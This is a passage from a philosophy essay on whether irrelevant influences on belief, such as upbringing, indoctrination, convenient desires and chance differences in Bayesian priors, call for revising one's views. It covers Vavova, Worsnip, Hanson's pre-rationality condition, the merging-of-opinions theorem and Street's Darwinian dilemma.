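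The two principles are harder to distinguish when confidence comes in degrees. Schoenfield's Caveman has no independent information about how reliably he judges whether God exists. If he has to put a number on his reliability and settles on one half, he looks like a subject who knows that the experimenters primed her, and GIRP seems to require as much revision of him as NIRP does. Vavova could answer that the subject's one half is based on the experimenters' findings, while Caveman's only expresses ignorance, which is not a reason to think oneself mistaken. This answer is plausible, but her position needs an account of degrees of confidence that preserves the difference, and her paper sets that topic aside.

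### Three versions of Cohen's case

In Vavova's first variation on Cohen's case, Oxford and Harvard each hire one of two chefs, assigned by coin toss. One chef sprinkles antidepressants on academics' food to cheer them up, and the drug can cause false beliefs that no facts will shift. Cohen knows about this chef but not where she works. He has an even chance of being at the university where she works, so he should lose confidence just as the woman in Primed should. He is worse off than she is, because he can't tell which of his beliefs the drug has distorted, and he may be unable to correct them if he finds out. This is one reason GIRP ends with "as far as you can".

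The second version is close to Cohen's own account of his life. He thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind. He then noticed the pattern among their graduates. If there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction, one of the two groups is wrong. If the groups were equal in size and every graduate held the local view, half of them would be right. Cohen has no independent reason to think the Harvard graduates are the ones who are wrong, so Vavova thinks he has to revise his belief. He could avoid this only by arguing that Harvard must have been the worse place to study, since the distinction is sound and Harvard would have led him to deny it. That argument relies on the belief in question.

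In the third version, students everywhere are in danger of following a charismatic teacher, Quine was magnetic, and Ayer was a bore. Cohen needn't worry here, because he could reasonably think that the error was more likely to be at Harvard, and his reasoning wouldn't depend on whether the distinction is sound. Vavova doesn't claim that Quine and Ayer were really like this. But the example shows how easily people could misuse the principle, since a graduate of almost any university can think of some respect in which its rival is worse, and he may stop looking once he has found one.

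Cohen has to set aside the distinction and the arguments for it, but not everything he learned at Oxford. If an Oxford psychology course taught him about charismatic teachers, he may use that knowledge. It is harder to say in general what a reasoner must set aside. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), Christensen defended an independence requirement for disagreements and argued that, properly understood, it does not have the bad consequences some philosophers feared. He later acknowledged in *Formulating Independence* (2019) that existing statements of such requirements tend to be vague or ambiguous. In one of his examples, a person draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that she is bad at statistical thinking. If she sets aside only that one calculation, she can repeat it and trust the second result. If she sets aside all her statistical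 thinking, she may be unable to interpret the test that showed she is bad at it. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer points to a similar ambiguity in Christensen's wording, since "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean a particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning.

Ana's case is easier. To judge whether the order of the arguments swayed her, she has to set aside her opinion about burglary and both arguments about it. She still knows that she and Bea are equally careful and that each preferred the argument she heard first. These facts give her an independent reason to doubt her preference. Bea has the same reason to doubt hers, so neither twin can count it in favour of her own side.

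### Beliefs that support everything else

Vavova's last variation shows a limit of GIRP. Suppose that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction, and that his belief in the distinction rests on nothing else. To judge his reliability independently, he would have to set aside the distinction and therefore all his beliefs. NIRP would then require him to lose confidence for failing to do something impossible. GIRP wouldn't, because with all his beliefs set aside he has no reason to think he is mistaken. Vavova thinks this is the right result, because something can count as evidence for a person only if he already takes other things for granted.

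But this seems to protect a belief merely because it is deep. Two people might learn the same discreditable facts about a teacher who gave them both the same belief. For one it is a minor opinion, and she has plenty of other beliefs from which to judge the teacher. The other has built her whole outlook on it. Under GIRP the first must revise and the second need not, although the teacher influenced the second far more. Schoenfield's argument also favoured convictions from early life. Neither argument gives a reason to think that deep convictions are more often true.

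Vavova could reply that her principle deals with local errors and that she never said global error was nothing to worry about. But whether an error counts as local depends on how a person's beliefs depend on one another, and upbringing can influence that too. A community may teach its children that nobody could know anything without its scriptures. If a child accepts this, her other beliefs will rest on the scriptures, and an error about them would be global.

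Hardly anyone's beliefs have this shape. The same child also believes that rain is wet, that her neighbours are mostly honest, and that children elsewhere grow up equally sure of other scriptures. Her elders may have told her that all this knowledge depends on scripture, but she would still believe it if she set the scripture aside. So she can use these other beliefs to judge her teachers, and GIRP applies to her. The pyramid protects only such things as trust in memory or in reasoning, which hardly differ from one upbringing to another. Standards for weighing evidence are a less clear case. Someone who learned as a child to trust elders over experiments can suspend the habit for a while, but she needs some standard by which to judge it, and GIRP doesn't determine which one.

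### Indoctrination

Other philosophers look at the kind of process that produced a belief, however deep the belief is. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once interested him in the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it. When the aunt now complains that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he grew up, DiPaolo and Simpson think she is accusing his teachers of indoctrination, not just pointing to an accident of birth.

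DiPaolo and Simpson use "indoctrination" to mean educational practices that produce an absolute and inflexible acceptance of a belief. Teachers discourage critical questions and present belief as loyalty to the group. They teach pupils to trust people who share the belief and distrust those who reject it. They also teach pupils to feel proud of accepting the belief and afraid or ashamed of giving it up, and they repeat it far more often than learning requires. Indoctrination comes in degrees, and some stern teaching doesn't count. A father who frightens a toddler away from a hot stove isn't indoctrinating her, because she can't yet follow his reasons and the warning won't stop her from following reasons later. DiPaolo and Simpson do object to telling a child that people who give up their faith in God go to hell.

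DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination is *anti-reliable*, meaning that in the actual world it produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think everyone should accept this, whatever their creed. A Christian believes that indoctrination into Islam or atheism gives children false beliefs, and a Muslim believes the same about indoctrination into Christianity. Suppose that five incompatible creeds each indoctrinate the same number of children. At most one creed is true, so at least 80 per cent of the children learn a false one. A woman who learns that she was indoctrinated should therefore be less confident in her creed. DiPaolo and Simpson compare her to a reader who is 90 per cent confident of a story because of a headline, then learns that it came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The reader should now think the story is probably false, though DiPaolo and Simpson assume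 that indoctrination is less misleading than *The Onion*.

This argument can challenge deep convictions because it doesn't require the believer to reason from neutral premises. She can use her own creed to conclude that indoctrination usually fails to produce true beliefs. But the argument works only if she can't also use her creed to conclude that her own community is the exception, so it still depends on something like the independence requirement.

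The figure of 80 per cent also applies only to doctrines on which the creeds differ. The creeds largely agree that people should keep promises and not kill, and communities use shame, loyalty and repetition to teach children this. If moral beliefs can be true, most people would say these methods have produced many true ones. So a woman whose parents shamed her into honesty has less reason to doubt the value of honesty than her sect's account of the creation. DiPaolo and Simpson say that most of their argument would survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable, although people would then have to revise less.

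DiPaolo and Simpson accept Vavova's reply to the sceptic but think she makes the problem too general. Vavova attributes the errors to human fallibility, while DiPaolo and Simpson stress that indoctrination exploits it. The difference affects what a person should do next. If a devout woman only asks herself whether she has treated her opponents fairly, she will probably decide that she has, since her teachers trained her to think little of them. DiPaolo and Simpson suggest that she find out how her teachers taught her. She could ask relatives and old teachers, revisit her school, compare experiences with people from other communities, or live elsewhere for a time.

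One of DiPaolo and Simpson's examples is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a deeply racist community. He describes how a child in such a community who meets an obviously brilliant Black person may hear that the person must have some white ancestry, so even a clear counterexample leaves the racist belief intact. Buchanan moved away at eighteen and came to see that what his elders had told him about race was false. DiPaolo and Simpson admit that others may investigate and find nothing, because the most effective indoctrination leaves people unable to recognize it.

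### Desire and convenience

People can also mislead themselves. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* discusses beliefs that fit a person's interests or desires suspiciously well. Connor, a billionaire, becomes convinced that income tax is theft. Bernie, a socialist politician with close ties to the unions, decides that freer trade would hurt the world's poor as well as American workers, which spares him from choosing between them. Both men are sincere and can give sophisticated arguments.

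Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when a desire to believe something influences how a person handles evidence. People usually can't believe something just because they want to. Instead, they look harder for evidence in its favour, give that evidence too much weight, and overlook other explanations. They don't notice themselves doing this, so they feel that they have simply followed the evidence.

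Worsnip argues that a belief's convenience is evidence of motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is very common, and the alternative is that unbiased thought just happened to lead Connor to the conclusion that suits him best. Such a coincidence is harder to believe when it recurs, as when a conservative judge claims to consider only the plain meaning of statutes but her readings always match her politics. Motivated reasoning often makes people misjudge their evidence, so a sign of it is also a sign of irrationality. Worsnip concludes that people should lose some confidence in a belief when they realize it is suspiciously convenient. Rereading the arguments is not enough, because the same desires affect the second reading.

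In *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), Avnur and Scott-Kakures had already examined influences that work through desire. They hold that discovering such an influence can undercut a person's justification, but they distinguish whether her evidence supports a belief from whether she is justified in the way she actually holds it. As Worsnip reports their view, the discovery affects only the second. So even if Connor's arguments are excellent, he would still have reason to distrust his being convinced by them. Worsnip thinks this concedes too much, and that the discovery can change what a person's total evidence supports.

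A university may also influence its students through desire, since a student who wants to fit in has a motive to find the local arguments convincing, even if nobody bullies him. Worsnip uses this to answer White's claim that disagreement is no more troubling when it follows people's backgrounds than when it is random. When opinions follow background or interest, both sides are more likely to have engaged in motivated reasoning, while a random split suggests at most that one side has reasoned badly.

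White grants that a person should worry if a coin flipped in her head determined her moral beliefs, because she would not really be reasoning. In Worsnip's version of the case, the coin starts a process of reasoning towards one side or the other, perhaps the best reasoning available for that side. Discovering this seems just as disturbing, even though she could now defend her belief with good arguments.

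Eyal Tal objects that evidence of one's own irrationality never gives a reason to change a belief. If the belief fits the rest of the evidence, the evidence of irrationality is misleading, and if it doesn't, the person should already have given the belief up, so the evidence of irrationality is superfluous. Worsnip replies that such evidence may still help someone who hasn't noticed her mistake. A thinker who always judged evidence perfectly would have no use for it, but having full information doesn't make people judge perfectly. An idealized Connor who knew every fact about taxation might still weigh those facts in his own favour, and he would have as much reason as the real Connor to ask why his conclusion suits him so well.

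Worsnip also thinks people should suspect their most basic premises, including premises about value, if they seem to have adopted them for the sake of a convenient conclusion. GIRP allows for this, because Connor can set aside his whole theory of property and still know that he is rich and that people tend to reason in their own favour. Those facts can give him grounds to suspect the theory, however basic it is.

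However, the truth is sometimes convenient. An enslaved man's belief that slavery was wrong suited his interests at least as well as the opposite belief suited his owner's. If only convenience counted, both men should have become less confident. Worsnip can say that convenience calls for only some loss of confidence, which the enslaved man's other reasons easily outweighed. That is surely right, but the owner also thought he had good reasons, and we can't tell whose reasons were better by asking whose belief was convenient. Ana and Bea are in a similar but milder position. If longer sentences reduce burglary, Ana can vote to protect her family without wondering whether the extra years in prison achieve anything, and if they don't, Bea never has to weigh prisoners against victims.

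### When the discovery is a reason to inquire

Besides lowering her confidence, the woman in Primed could find out more about the effects of pet therapy or about the experiment. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that philosophers have neglected this kind of response. In what Yarandi calls *doomed* cases, a person should give up the belief, as when she learns that a skilled hypnotist biased her towards it. Other cases are *innocuous*. A boy who studied the litmus test because his father promised him a toy has no reason to doubt that vinegar turns litmus red. In a *gray* case, the discovery is worrying but doesn't require the person to give up her belief.

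Yarandi explains gray cases with a story about forged documents. After two months in a library, Jane concludes that Catherine the Great used to sing Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that someone has planted forgeries in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. If each is equally likely, the chance that it was hers is about one in 800, which is far too low to make her give up her conclusion but is a reason to telephone the library. The library tells her that forgeries had replaced over 90 per cent of its historical documents six months before she began, and now she should give up the belief. Only Jane's knowledge of the forgery has changed. Yarandi thinks knowledge makes the same difference with upbringing, so the same fact about a person's childhood can be innocuous, gray or doomed, depending on how precisely she can describe its effect on her.

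He calls Jane's reason to telephone *commendatory*. Calling would make her a more trustworthy source of information, but if she has lost interest in Catherine the Great, she deserves no criticism as a believer for not calling.

Yarandi's main example of a gray case is Silvia, an apolitical historian of medicine whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read them suggests that Silvia's childhood may have left her with an unconscious sympathy for communists. Yarandi thinks Silvia can keep her belief but has reason to investigate. She could try to measure the bias, perhaps with psychological tests, look for more evidence about the outbreak, or show the documents to people with different upbringings and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

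Further evidence can make a bias harmless even if the bias never goes away. In another of Yarandi's examples, Dan grows up with an abusive father who believes that the sun goes round the earth, and Dan's resentment biases him towards the opposite view. Dan later takes a doctorate in astronomy. His resentment helped to form his belief, but he now knows too much about the solar system for the bias to matter.

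Yarandi describes the search for more evidence as a search for evidence that supports Silvia's belief, which motivated reasoning would lead her to look for anyway. She would do better to look for records that could show the quarantine had failed. He also concentrates on whether she should give up the belief outright, though he allows in a note that a gray case may give her sufficient reason to lower her confidence. If it does, the case is an ordinary application of GIRP with a weak reason, and Yarandi adds only the advice to find out more.

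Many discoveries about upbringing are gray, because people seldom have an estimate of their chance of error like the one in Primed. Sometimes they can get one. Ana could give the two arguments about the burglary bill to a hundred strangers, half of them in each order, and count how many side with the argument they read first. If the order makes no difference to the strangers, she has little reason to worry about it. If nearly all of them prefer whichever argument they read first, she is in much the same position as the woman with the puppy.

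## The view that chance differences in priors should be discounted

Ana could also simply collect more evidence about burglary. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence, and revises them by a fixed rule as the evidence arrives. If that rule always led people to the same conclusion, chance differences in their priors would hardly matter.

Suppose Ana starts with odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.9) that longer sentences reduce burglary, and Bea starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 0.1). Ten districts lengthen their sentences, and burglary falls in every one. The twins agree that a fall is twice as likely if longer sentences work as if they don't, and that the districts don't influence one another. Under Bayes' rule, each twin doubles her odds for each district. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so Ana ends at 9,216 to 1 and Bea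 at 1,024 to 9, or about 114 to 1.

| Districts reporting a fall | Ana's probability | Bea's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.182 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.471 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.01 |

Ana's odds remain 81 times Bea's throughout, but the evidence brings both twins so close to certainty that their probabilities barely differ. The difference could still matter if a mistake would be disastrous, because Bea ends up assigning about 80 times as much probability as Ana does to longer sentences being useless.

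### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind. Let P be Ana's prior and Q be Bea's, each covering every endless sequence of observations the twins might make together. After n observations, the distance between their opinions is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A:

dₙ = sup over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

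The theorem requires P to give probability zero to every event to which Q gives probability zero. P is then *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q. If the condition holds, dₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability 1 according to P, so Ana should be sure that she and Bea will come to agree. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, Bea should be sure of it too. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the requirement as agreement about which events are possible.

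The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two priors gave to everything observed so far. This ratio starts at 1. In the burglary example, with Ana's probability as the numerator, it rises to 1.73 after one district and 8.92 after ten, and it can never pass 9. Under the theorem's condition, Ana can be sure that the ratio will settle at some finite number above zero. If the twins still gave clearly different probabilities to what they would see next, the next observation would change the ratio again. So once the ratio has almost stopped changing, their predictions must be nearly the same.

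### Where the difference survives

If Bea had started at zero instead of 0.1, no number of doublings would change her probability. She would expect Ana to come to agree with her eventually as the reports came in, while Ana would think there was a 0.9 probability that they would never agree.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that the condition depends little on how close two opinions are. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 can satisfy it, while zero and one in a million do not. Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires people to meet the condition. When there are enough possibilities, as with the exact duration of a prizefight, everyone has to give some of them probability zero, and no principle determines whose zeros a person should match.

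Agreement can also come very slowly. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads about 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent, when the true figure is 65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 percentage points on some prediction about the long run. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this coin, because both people spread their probability over every possible bias and so give probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. Showing that they will agree requires a different theorem.

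Parliament will not wait for 600 districts to report. If it votes after one has reported, the twins' credences will be about 0.95 and 0.18, and their opinions of the bill will still depend mostly on their priors.

Ana and Bea agreed about what each report meant. Nielsen and Stewart show that when two Bayesians disagree about what evidence means, it can drive them further apart without either making a mistake. In their example, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from party X and two from party Y. The first expert puts party X's chance of winning at 5 in 12, and the second puts it at 7 in 12. They then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks party X has chosen its weaker candidate and party Y its stronger one, so her probability that X will win falls to 1 in 3. The second thinks party X has chosen the strongest of all four candidates, so his rises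 to 2 in 3.

The theorem also assumes that the evidence would eventually settle every question on which the two people have an opinion. No sequence of observations seems likely to settle whether there are analytic truths, so Cohen could not rely on the theorem to conclude that philosophers trained at Oxford and Harvard would eventually agree. For convictions like his, a difference in priors may last for life.

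### Common priors

Economists say that people have *common priors* if they would all assign the same probabilities given the same information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with common priors cannot knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) explains the proof with an example in which John and Mary both see a car speed away. John estimates that it is X years old and Mary that it is Y years old. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. John's estimate is X in every situation where all this is true, so if he knew only that he was in one of those situations, he would still say X. Mary would still say Y for the same reason. But they would then have the same information, so because they have common priors, their estimates must be the same and X must equal Y.

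Without common priors the proof fails, and theorists disagree about whether rational people must have them. Some hold that only a difference in information can justify a difference in belief. Others treat priors like preferences, none of which is more rational than another. Many people take a middle position, on which one person should keep the same prior throughout life but two people may have different priors from birth. Cowen and Hanson question whether the requirement to share a prior should stop at a single person. If a woman must share the prior of her earlier self because that self caused her to exist, the same reasoning could require her to share her parents' prior and, through a common ancestor, everyone else's.

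### Hanson's pre-rationality condition

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) argues from the origins of priors. He imagines someone who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter adjusted her brain to give her odd beliefs. It seems irrational for her to keep the conviction. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because you happened to inherit different genes.

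Standard Bayesian models can't express this thought because they assume that everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody in the model can ask how likely she was to receive a different one. Hanson adds an earlier stage. In an ordinary model, a state ω settles every question about the world. Hanson pairs each state with a list p = (p₁, p₂, …) of each person's prior. Person i's *pre-prior* qᵢ is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what she would reasonably believe about the world, and about the process that assigns priors, if she did not yet know which prior she would get.

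The *pre-rationality condition* connects the two stages:

qᵢ(Ẽ | p) = p̃ᵢ(Ẽ | p)

Here E is any event in the world, and the tilde marks the same event, or the same prior, as it appears in the larger model. Hanson defines the right-hand side as pᵢ(E), so the condition amounts to

qᵢ(Ẽ | p₁, p₂, …, pᵢ, …) = pᵢ(E)

On Hanson's view, a person's prior must match what she would believe if she started from her pre-prior and then learned which priors everyone received. People learn about genetics and culture only later in life, so Hanson also gives a version in which the prior and the pre-prior are both conditioned on some background information B.

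A coin shows how much this demands. Suppose a fair coin determines a woman's prior in some event E. If it lands heads she will start at 0.7, and if it lands tails she will start at 0.3. The coin has no effect on E, so her pre-prior should give E the same probability, x, after either result:

q(E | prior of 0.7) = q(E | prior of 0.3) = x

But the pre-rationality condition requires

q(E | prior of 0.7) = 0.7

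q(E | prior of 0.3) = 0.3

So x would have to be both 0.7 and 0.3, which is impossible. She could satisfy both equations only by giving up the assumption that the coin and E are unrelated. She would have to believe that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when E is true and 30 per cent when E is false.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. If either believes that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, the condition requires the two priors to agree about its size. To go on disagreeing, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe had been more likely. He must also believe that his colleague's prior had no such connection with the truth,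 except through its connection with his own.

Ordinary accounts of where attitudes come from don't support such beliefs. If there is a gene for optimism, siblings inherit it by chance, and they are no more likely to inherit it when optimism is warranted. Children copy the adults around them, but they are not obviously better at copying the ones who are right. Some children may learn more from what they see, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information. If the twins Ana and Bea start at 0.7 and 0.3 on some question about crime because Ana has a more cautious temperament, and both think they got their temperaments by chance, Hanson's condition rules out the difference.

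The argument relies only on consistency among one person's beliefs and doesn't assume that the evidence permits just one rational answer, so permissivists have to respond to it too. It is also more demanding than Vavova's principle. On this argument, people should discount their priors even without independent evidence that they have made a mistake, provided the process treated them and their rivals alike.

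### Which number should replace them

The condition rules out the pair of priors but does not determine what should replace it. The woman could satisfy it by having a prior of 0.7 however the coin landed, or 0.5, or 0.01. Hanson also does not require everyone to have the same pre-prior. If the coin landed heads and gave her 0.7, she may well find 0.7 the natural value for x. Her actual prior then satisfies the condition, and only the prior she would have had after tails violates it. Had the coin landed tails, she could have defended 0.3 in the same way.

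In *Reflections on Prerationality*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai considers an AI whose prior was set to 0.7 or 0.3 by a coin flip, and suggests that it move to 0.5. The version with the high prior can work out that if it moved to 0.5, the version with the low prior would reason the same way and move there too. No other number has this symmetry. But the suggestion works only because 0.7 and 0.3 are equally far from 0.5. With priors of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 0.66, and pre-rationality gives no reason to prefer either method.

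Abram Demski, another contributor to the forum, thinks it is reasonable for two people to do something like average their beliefs when they find that only genetic chance explains the difference. In the discussion of Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, one participant objected that averaging worthless opinions yields another worthless opinion. The reply was that averaging reduces the expected squared error, where the error is the difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

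The coin example shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Before the toss, the woman can expect an average error of 0.29 if she keeps whichever prior she gets and 0.25 if she moves to 0.5, whether E is true or false. But once she holds a prior of 0.7, she expects an error of 0.21 if she keeps it and 0.25 if she moves, so by her own estimate the correction makes her less accurate. She would welcome it only if she were willing to judge as if she didn't yet know her prior, and the main dispute is about whether she has to do that.

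### Whether anyone has a pre-prior

Demski shares Hanson's intuition but doubts the method. A pre-prior is a construction that Hanson adds to a person's real beliefs, and it is unclear why she should change her mind to satisfy a condition on beliefs she doesn't have. Someone could say that the pre-prior describes what she would believe if she had a different prior. Demski finds this less objectionable but doubts that it is the right way to make the idea precise.

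The condition also applies to very bad priors. A woman today may know that if she had grown up in a village in 1500, she would have started out almost certain that witches cause storms. Pre-rationality requires her to be almost certain that witches cause storms, on the supposition that she had received that prior. She will sensibly reply that she would have been wrong. As Demski reads him, Dai objected on similar grounds that pre-rationality implies a belief that the process that created you was itself rational. Hanson replied in the comments that the point was to consider what information there is in how you were created, and that he didn't see much connection with having a rational creator.

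Demski therefore suggests a milder reading. People need not regard their inherited priors as rational, but once they learn how chance shaped them, they should correct for it by moving towards the average for the species. On this reading, the woman who knows about the village has done nothing wrong as long as her present beliefs include the correction. This demand is more plausible, but Hanson's equation doesn't determine how large the correction should be. It also isn't obvious why the average should cover the species rather than, say, educated adults.

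Dai also complained that Hanson does not explain how to become pre-rational. A robot with an arbitrary prior can obey every law of probability, discover that it fails Hanson's condition, and have no rule for what to do next. Hanson answered that he was only proposing one more constraint on rationality, and that a procedure that makes any reasoner fully rational is too hard to find all at once. Demski thought this overstated what Dai was asking for, since the robot was already rational by ordinary Bayesian standards. He compared the paper to John Nash's first description of equilibrium in games. It would have been unfair to ask Nash how players reach an equilibrium, but later work suggested that they often can't, which counts against the assumptions behind the idea of equilibrium.

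Demski describes one case in which correction does work. Cosmic rays sometimes strike a robot's memory and alter its probabilities. Its designers can program it to repair itself whenever it finds evidence of a strike, if the damage is not too great. This is possible because the robot had other beliefs before the strike, including beliefs about what to do after one. The flea case is similar, since the victim presumably had an ordinary view of fleas before the experiment. But a child whose genes and upbringing made her cautious has no earlier, less cautious beliefs to restore.

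Yudkowsky rejects the demand at a more basic level. According to the discussion of Demski's post, he holds that justification has to stop somewhere, because nobody can support every belief with an infinite chain of unbiased steps. A person therefore need not give up a prior just because a biased process created it. This is a good answer to anyone who asks for a prior with a perfect history. Hanson asks for less, because his condition compares a person's prior with her own beliefs about how she got it. If she believes that a coin chose between 0.7 and 0.3, she can't defend 0.7 by saying that she had to start somewhere, because the same would be true of 0.3. She can still reply that this objection gives her no reason to prefer 0.5.

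### The brain probe

Hanson returned to the argument twelve years after the paper appeared, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He imagines someone who learns that a few minutes ago a stranger pushed a probe into her brain and changed her prior at random. She would probably want to reverse the change, and Hanson concludes that some causes of a prior are less rational than others. He says that a person who keeps an unusual prior must believe "my prior had special origins", and argues that the easy way to avoid this belief is to have the same prior as everyone else.

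The new example has the same limitation as the flea example, because the victim of the probe had a prior a few minutes earlier and can go back to it. The post's title is also stronger than its argument, since Hanson writes that the condition *usually* favours common priors and that priors must *typically* be common. People who have some reason to think their priors had special origins may keep them.

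### Probabilities and wants

Dai asked why the reasoning should apply only to beliefs. If people should think as though they had learned which prior they received, perhaps they should also act as though they had learned which desires they received. Learning a fact changes what a person believes, but in the standard model it doesn't change her basic desires. This extended condition would therefore require all the people she might have been to have the same desires, ruling out chance differences in what people want. Dai thought this absurd and took it as evidence against pre-rationality, unless someone could explain why the condition should cover only beliefs.

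Hanson's explanation was that beliefs are about the world, while values are about the person who has them. If a person changes while the world stays the same, she has no reason to change her beliefs, but she may have good reason to change her values. Dai was not convinced that this distinction exactly matches the one between probabilities and desires. Demski also finds the distinction somewhat fuzzy, but he thinks that averaging values with another person is not reasonable in the way that averaging beliefs is.

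It is hard to separate a person's beliefs from her values by observing her choices. In the usual theory of choice, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by how much she cares about it and picks the action with the highest total. An observer could therefore explain Ana's vote by saying that she thinks burglary is very likely to rise, or that she thinks a rise is less likely but dislikes burglary more, with matching adjustments to her other probabilities and values. Hanson accepts this but points out that calling an event unlikely is different from saying that it matters little to you.

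Suppose Ana and Bea reach the last row of the table, where both are more than 99 per cent sure that longer sentences reduce burglary. They could still vote on opposite sides, because Ana puts her family first and Bea gives prisoners equal weight. The merging theorem and Hanson's condition concern probabilities, so neither provides a rule for differences in what people want.

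## Whether the origin of a value can count against it

Ana got her loyalty to relatives from her household. Her household counts as an irrelevant influence on that loyalty only if there is a truth about how much people owe their kin. If she prefers tea to coffee because her parents drank tea, her preference can't be false, and learning where it came from gives her no reason to change it. We can't say whether the origin of her loyalty counts against it until we know whether the loyalty is more like a belief or more like a taste for tea.

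A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it. Several philosophers have made such arguments against moral views by appealing to evolution. Kahane observes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that these arguments presuppose objectivism about morality and that people often overlook this.

Some of what looks like a value is a belief about facts. Ana may put her family first partly because she thinks nobody else will look after them. If she learns that neighbours and public services would, she has a reason to reconsider, on any account of what values are. The hard case is the loyalty that remains once she has the facts right. Whether its origin counts against it depends on what would make the loyalty correct: a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, its fit with Ana's other values, or the agreement of all fully rational people.

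### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Realists about value hold that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, even those we would have after reflection. If they are right, Ana could be wrong about what she owes her relatives even if nobody would ever think so, and her upbringing could mislead her about this just as it could mislead her about burglary.

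Sharon Street thinks this makes values far too vulnerable to their origins. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought that plants matter more than people, or that they have reason to scream at an object because it is purple. But creatures who saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

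Street thinks natural selection shaped tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later put into words. The tendencies are simpler than moral opinions, which she doesn't suppose people inherit through their genes. If we had evolved like lions, males would often feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and our considered morality would probably be different too. She admits that this history is speculative and asks only what would follow if something like it were true.

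The realist has to say whether natural selection had any relation to the independent moral truths. If it had none, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our value judgements would probably be wrong.

A realist may answer that people also reflect on their value judgements and can correct them that way. Street replies that people can assess a value judgement only by using other value judgements, which have the same history. If most of the original judgements were wrong, most of the judgements used to correct them are wrong too. Ideal reflection has the same problem, because giving a person more facts and more time doesn't give her values that her past never influenced.

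If selection did instead have a relation to the moral truths, the realist must say that our ancestors left more descendants because they could grasp those truths. Street calls this the *tracking account*. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which value judgements spread because of the behaviour they produced, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who believed they should care for their children tended to do so, and so more of their children survived, whether or not the belief was true.

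Street prefers the adaptive link account for three reasons. It doesn't need to assume that there are independent moral truths. It is also clearer. An animal that notices a fire can avoid being burned, but an irreducible moral truth can't physically harm anyone, so it is unclear how noticing one would help. Finally, the account explains more, including the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't say that people acquired it by perceiving a truth.

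*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists might say that moral insight is a by-product of something selection did favour, such as general intelligence, just as people can do astrophysics although selection never favoured that ability. Street asks how that other capacity is related to moral truth. If it is unrelated, the realist is again relying on a coincidence, which she finds as hard to believe as the human eye arising by accident. If it is related, the realist still has to explain how selection produced a basic grasp of moral truth.

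The comparison with astrophysics is better than she allows, since reasoning that developed for practical problems clearly extends to remote ones. But astronomers can check their conclusions against observations that don't depend on their theories. The realist needs a similar check in ethics, and intelligence alone doesn't provide one.

Street concludes that we should give up realism. She thinks a similar dilemma arises for any cause of our values, not only evolution, that meets two conditions. It has shaped our values so extensively that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and its effects have a better scientific explanation than that it tracked the truth.

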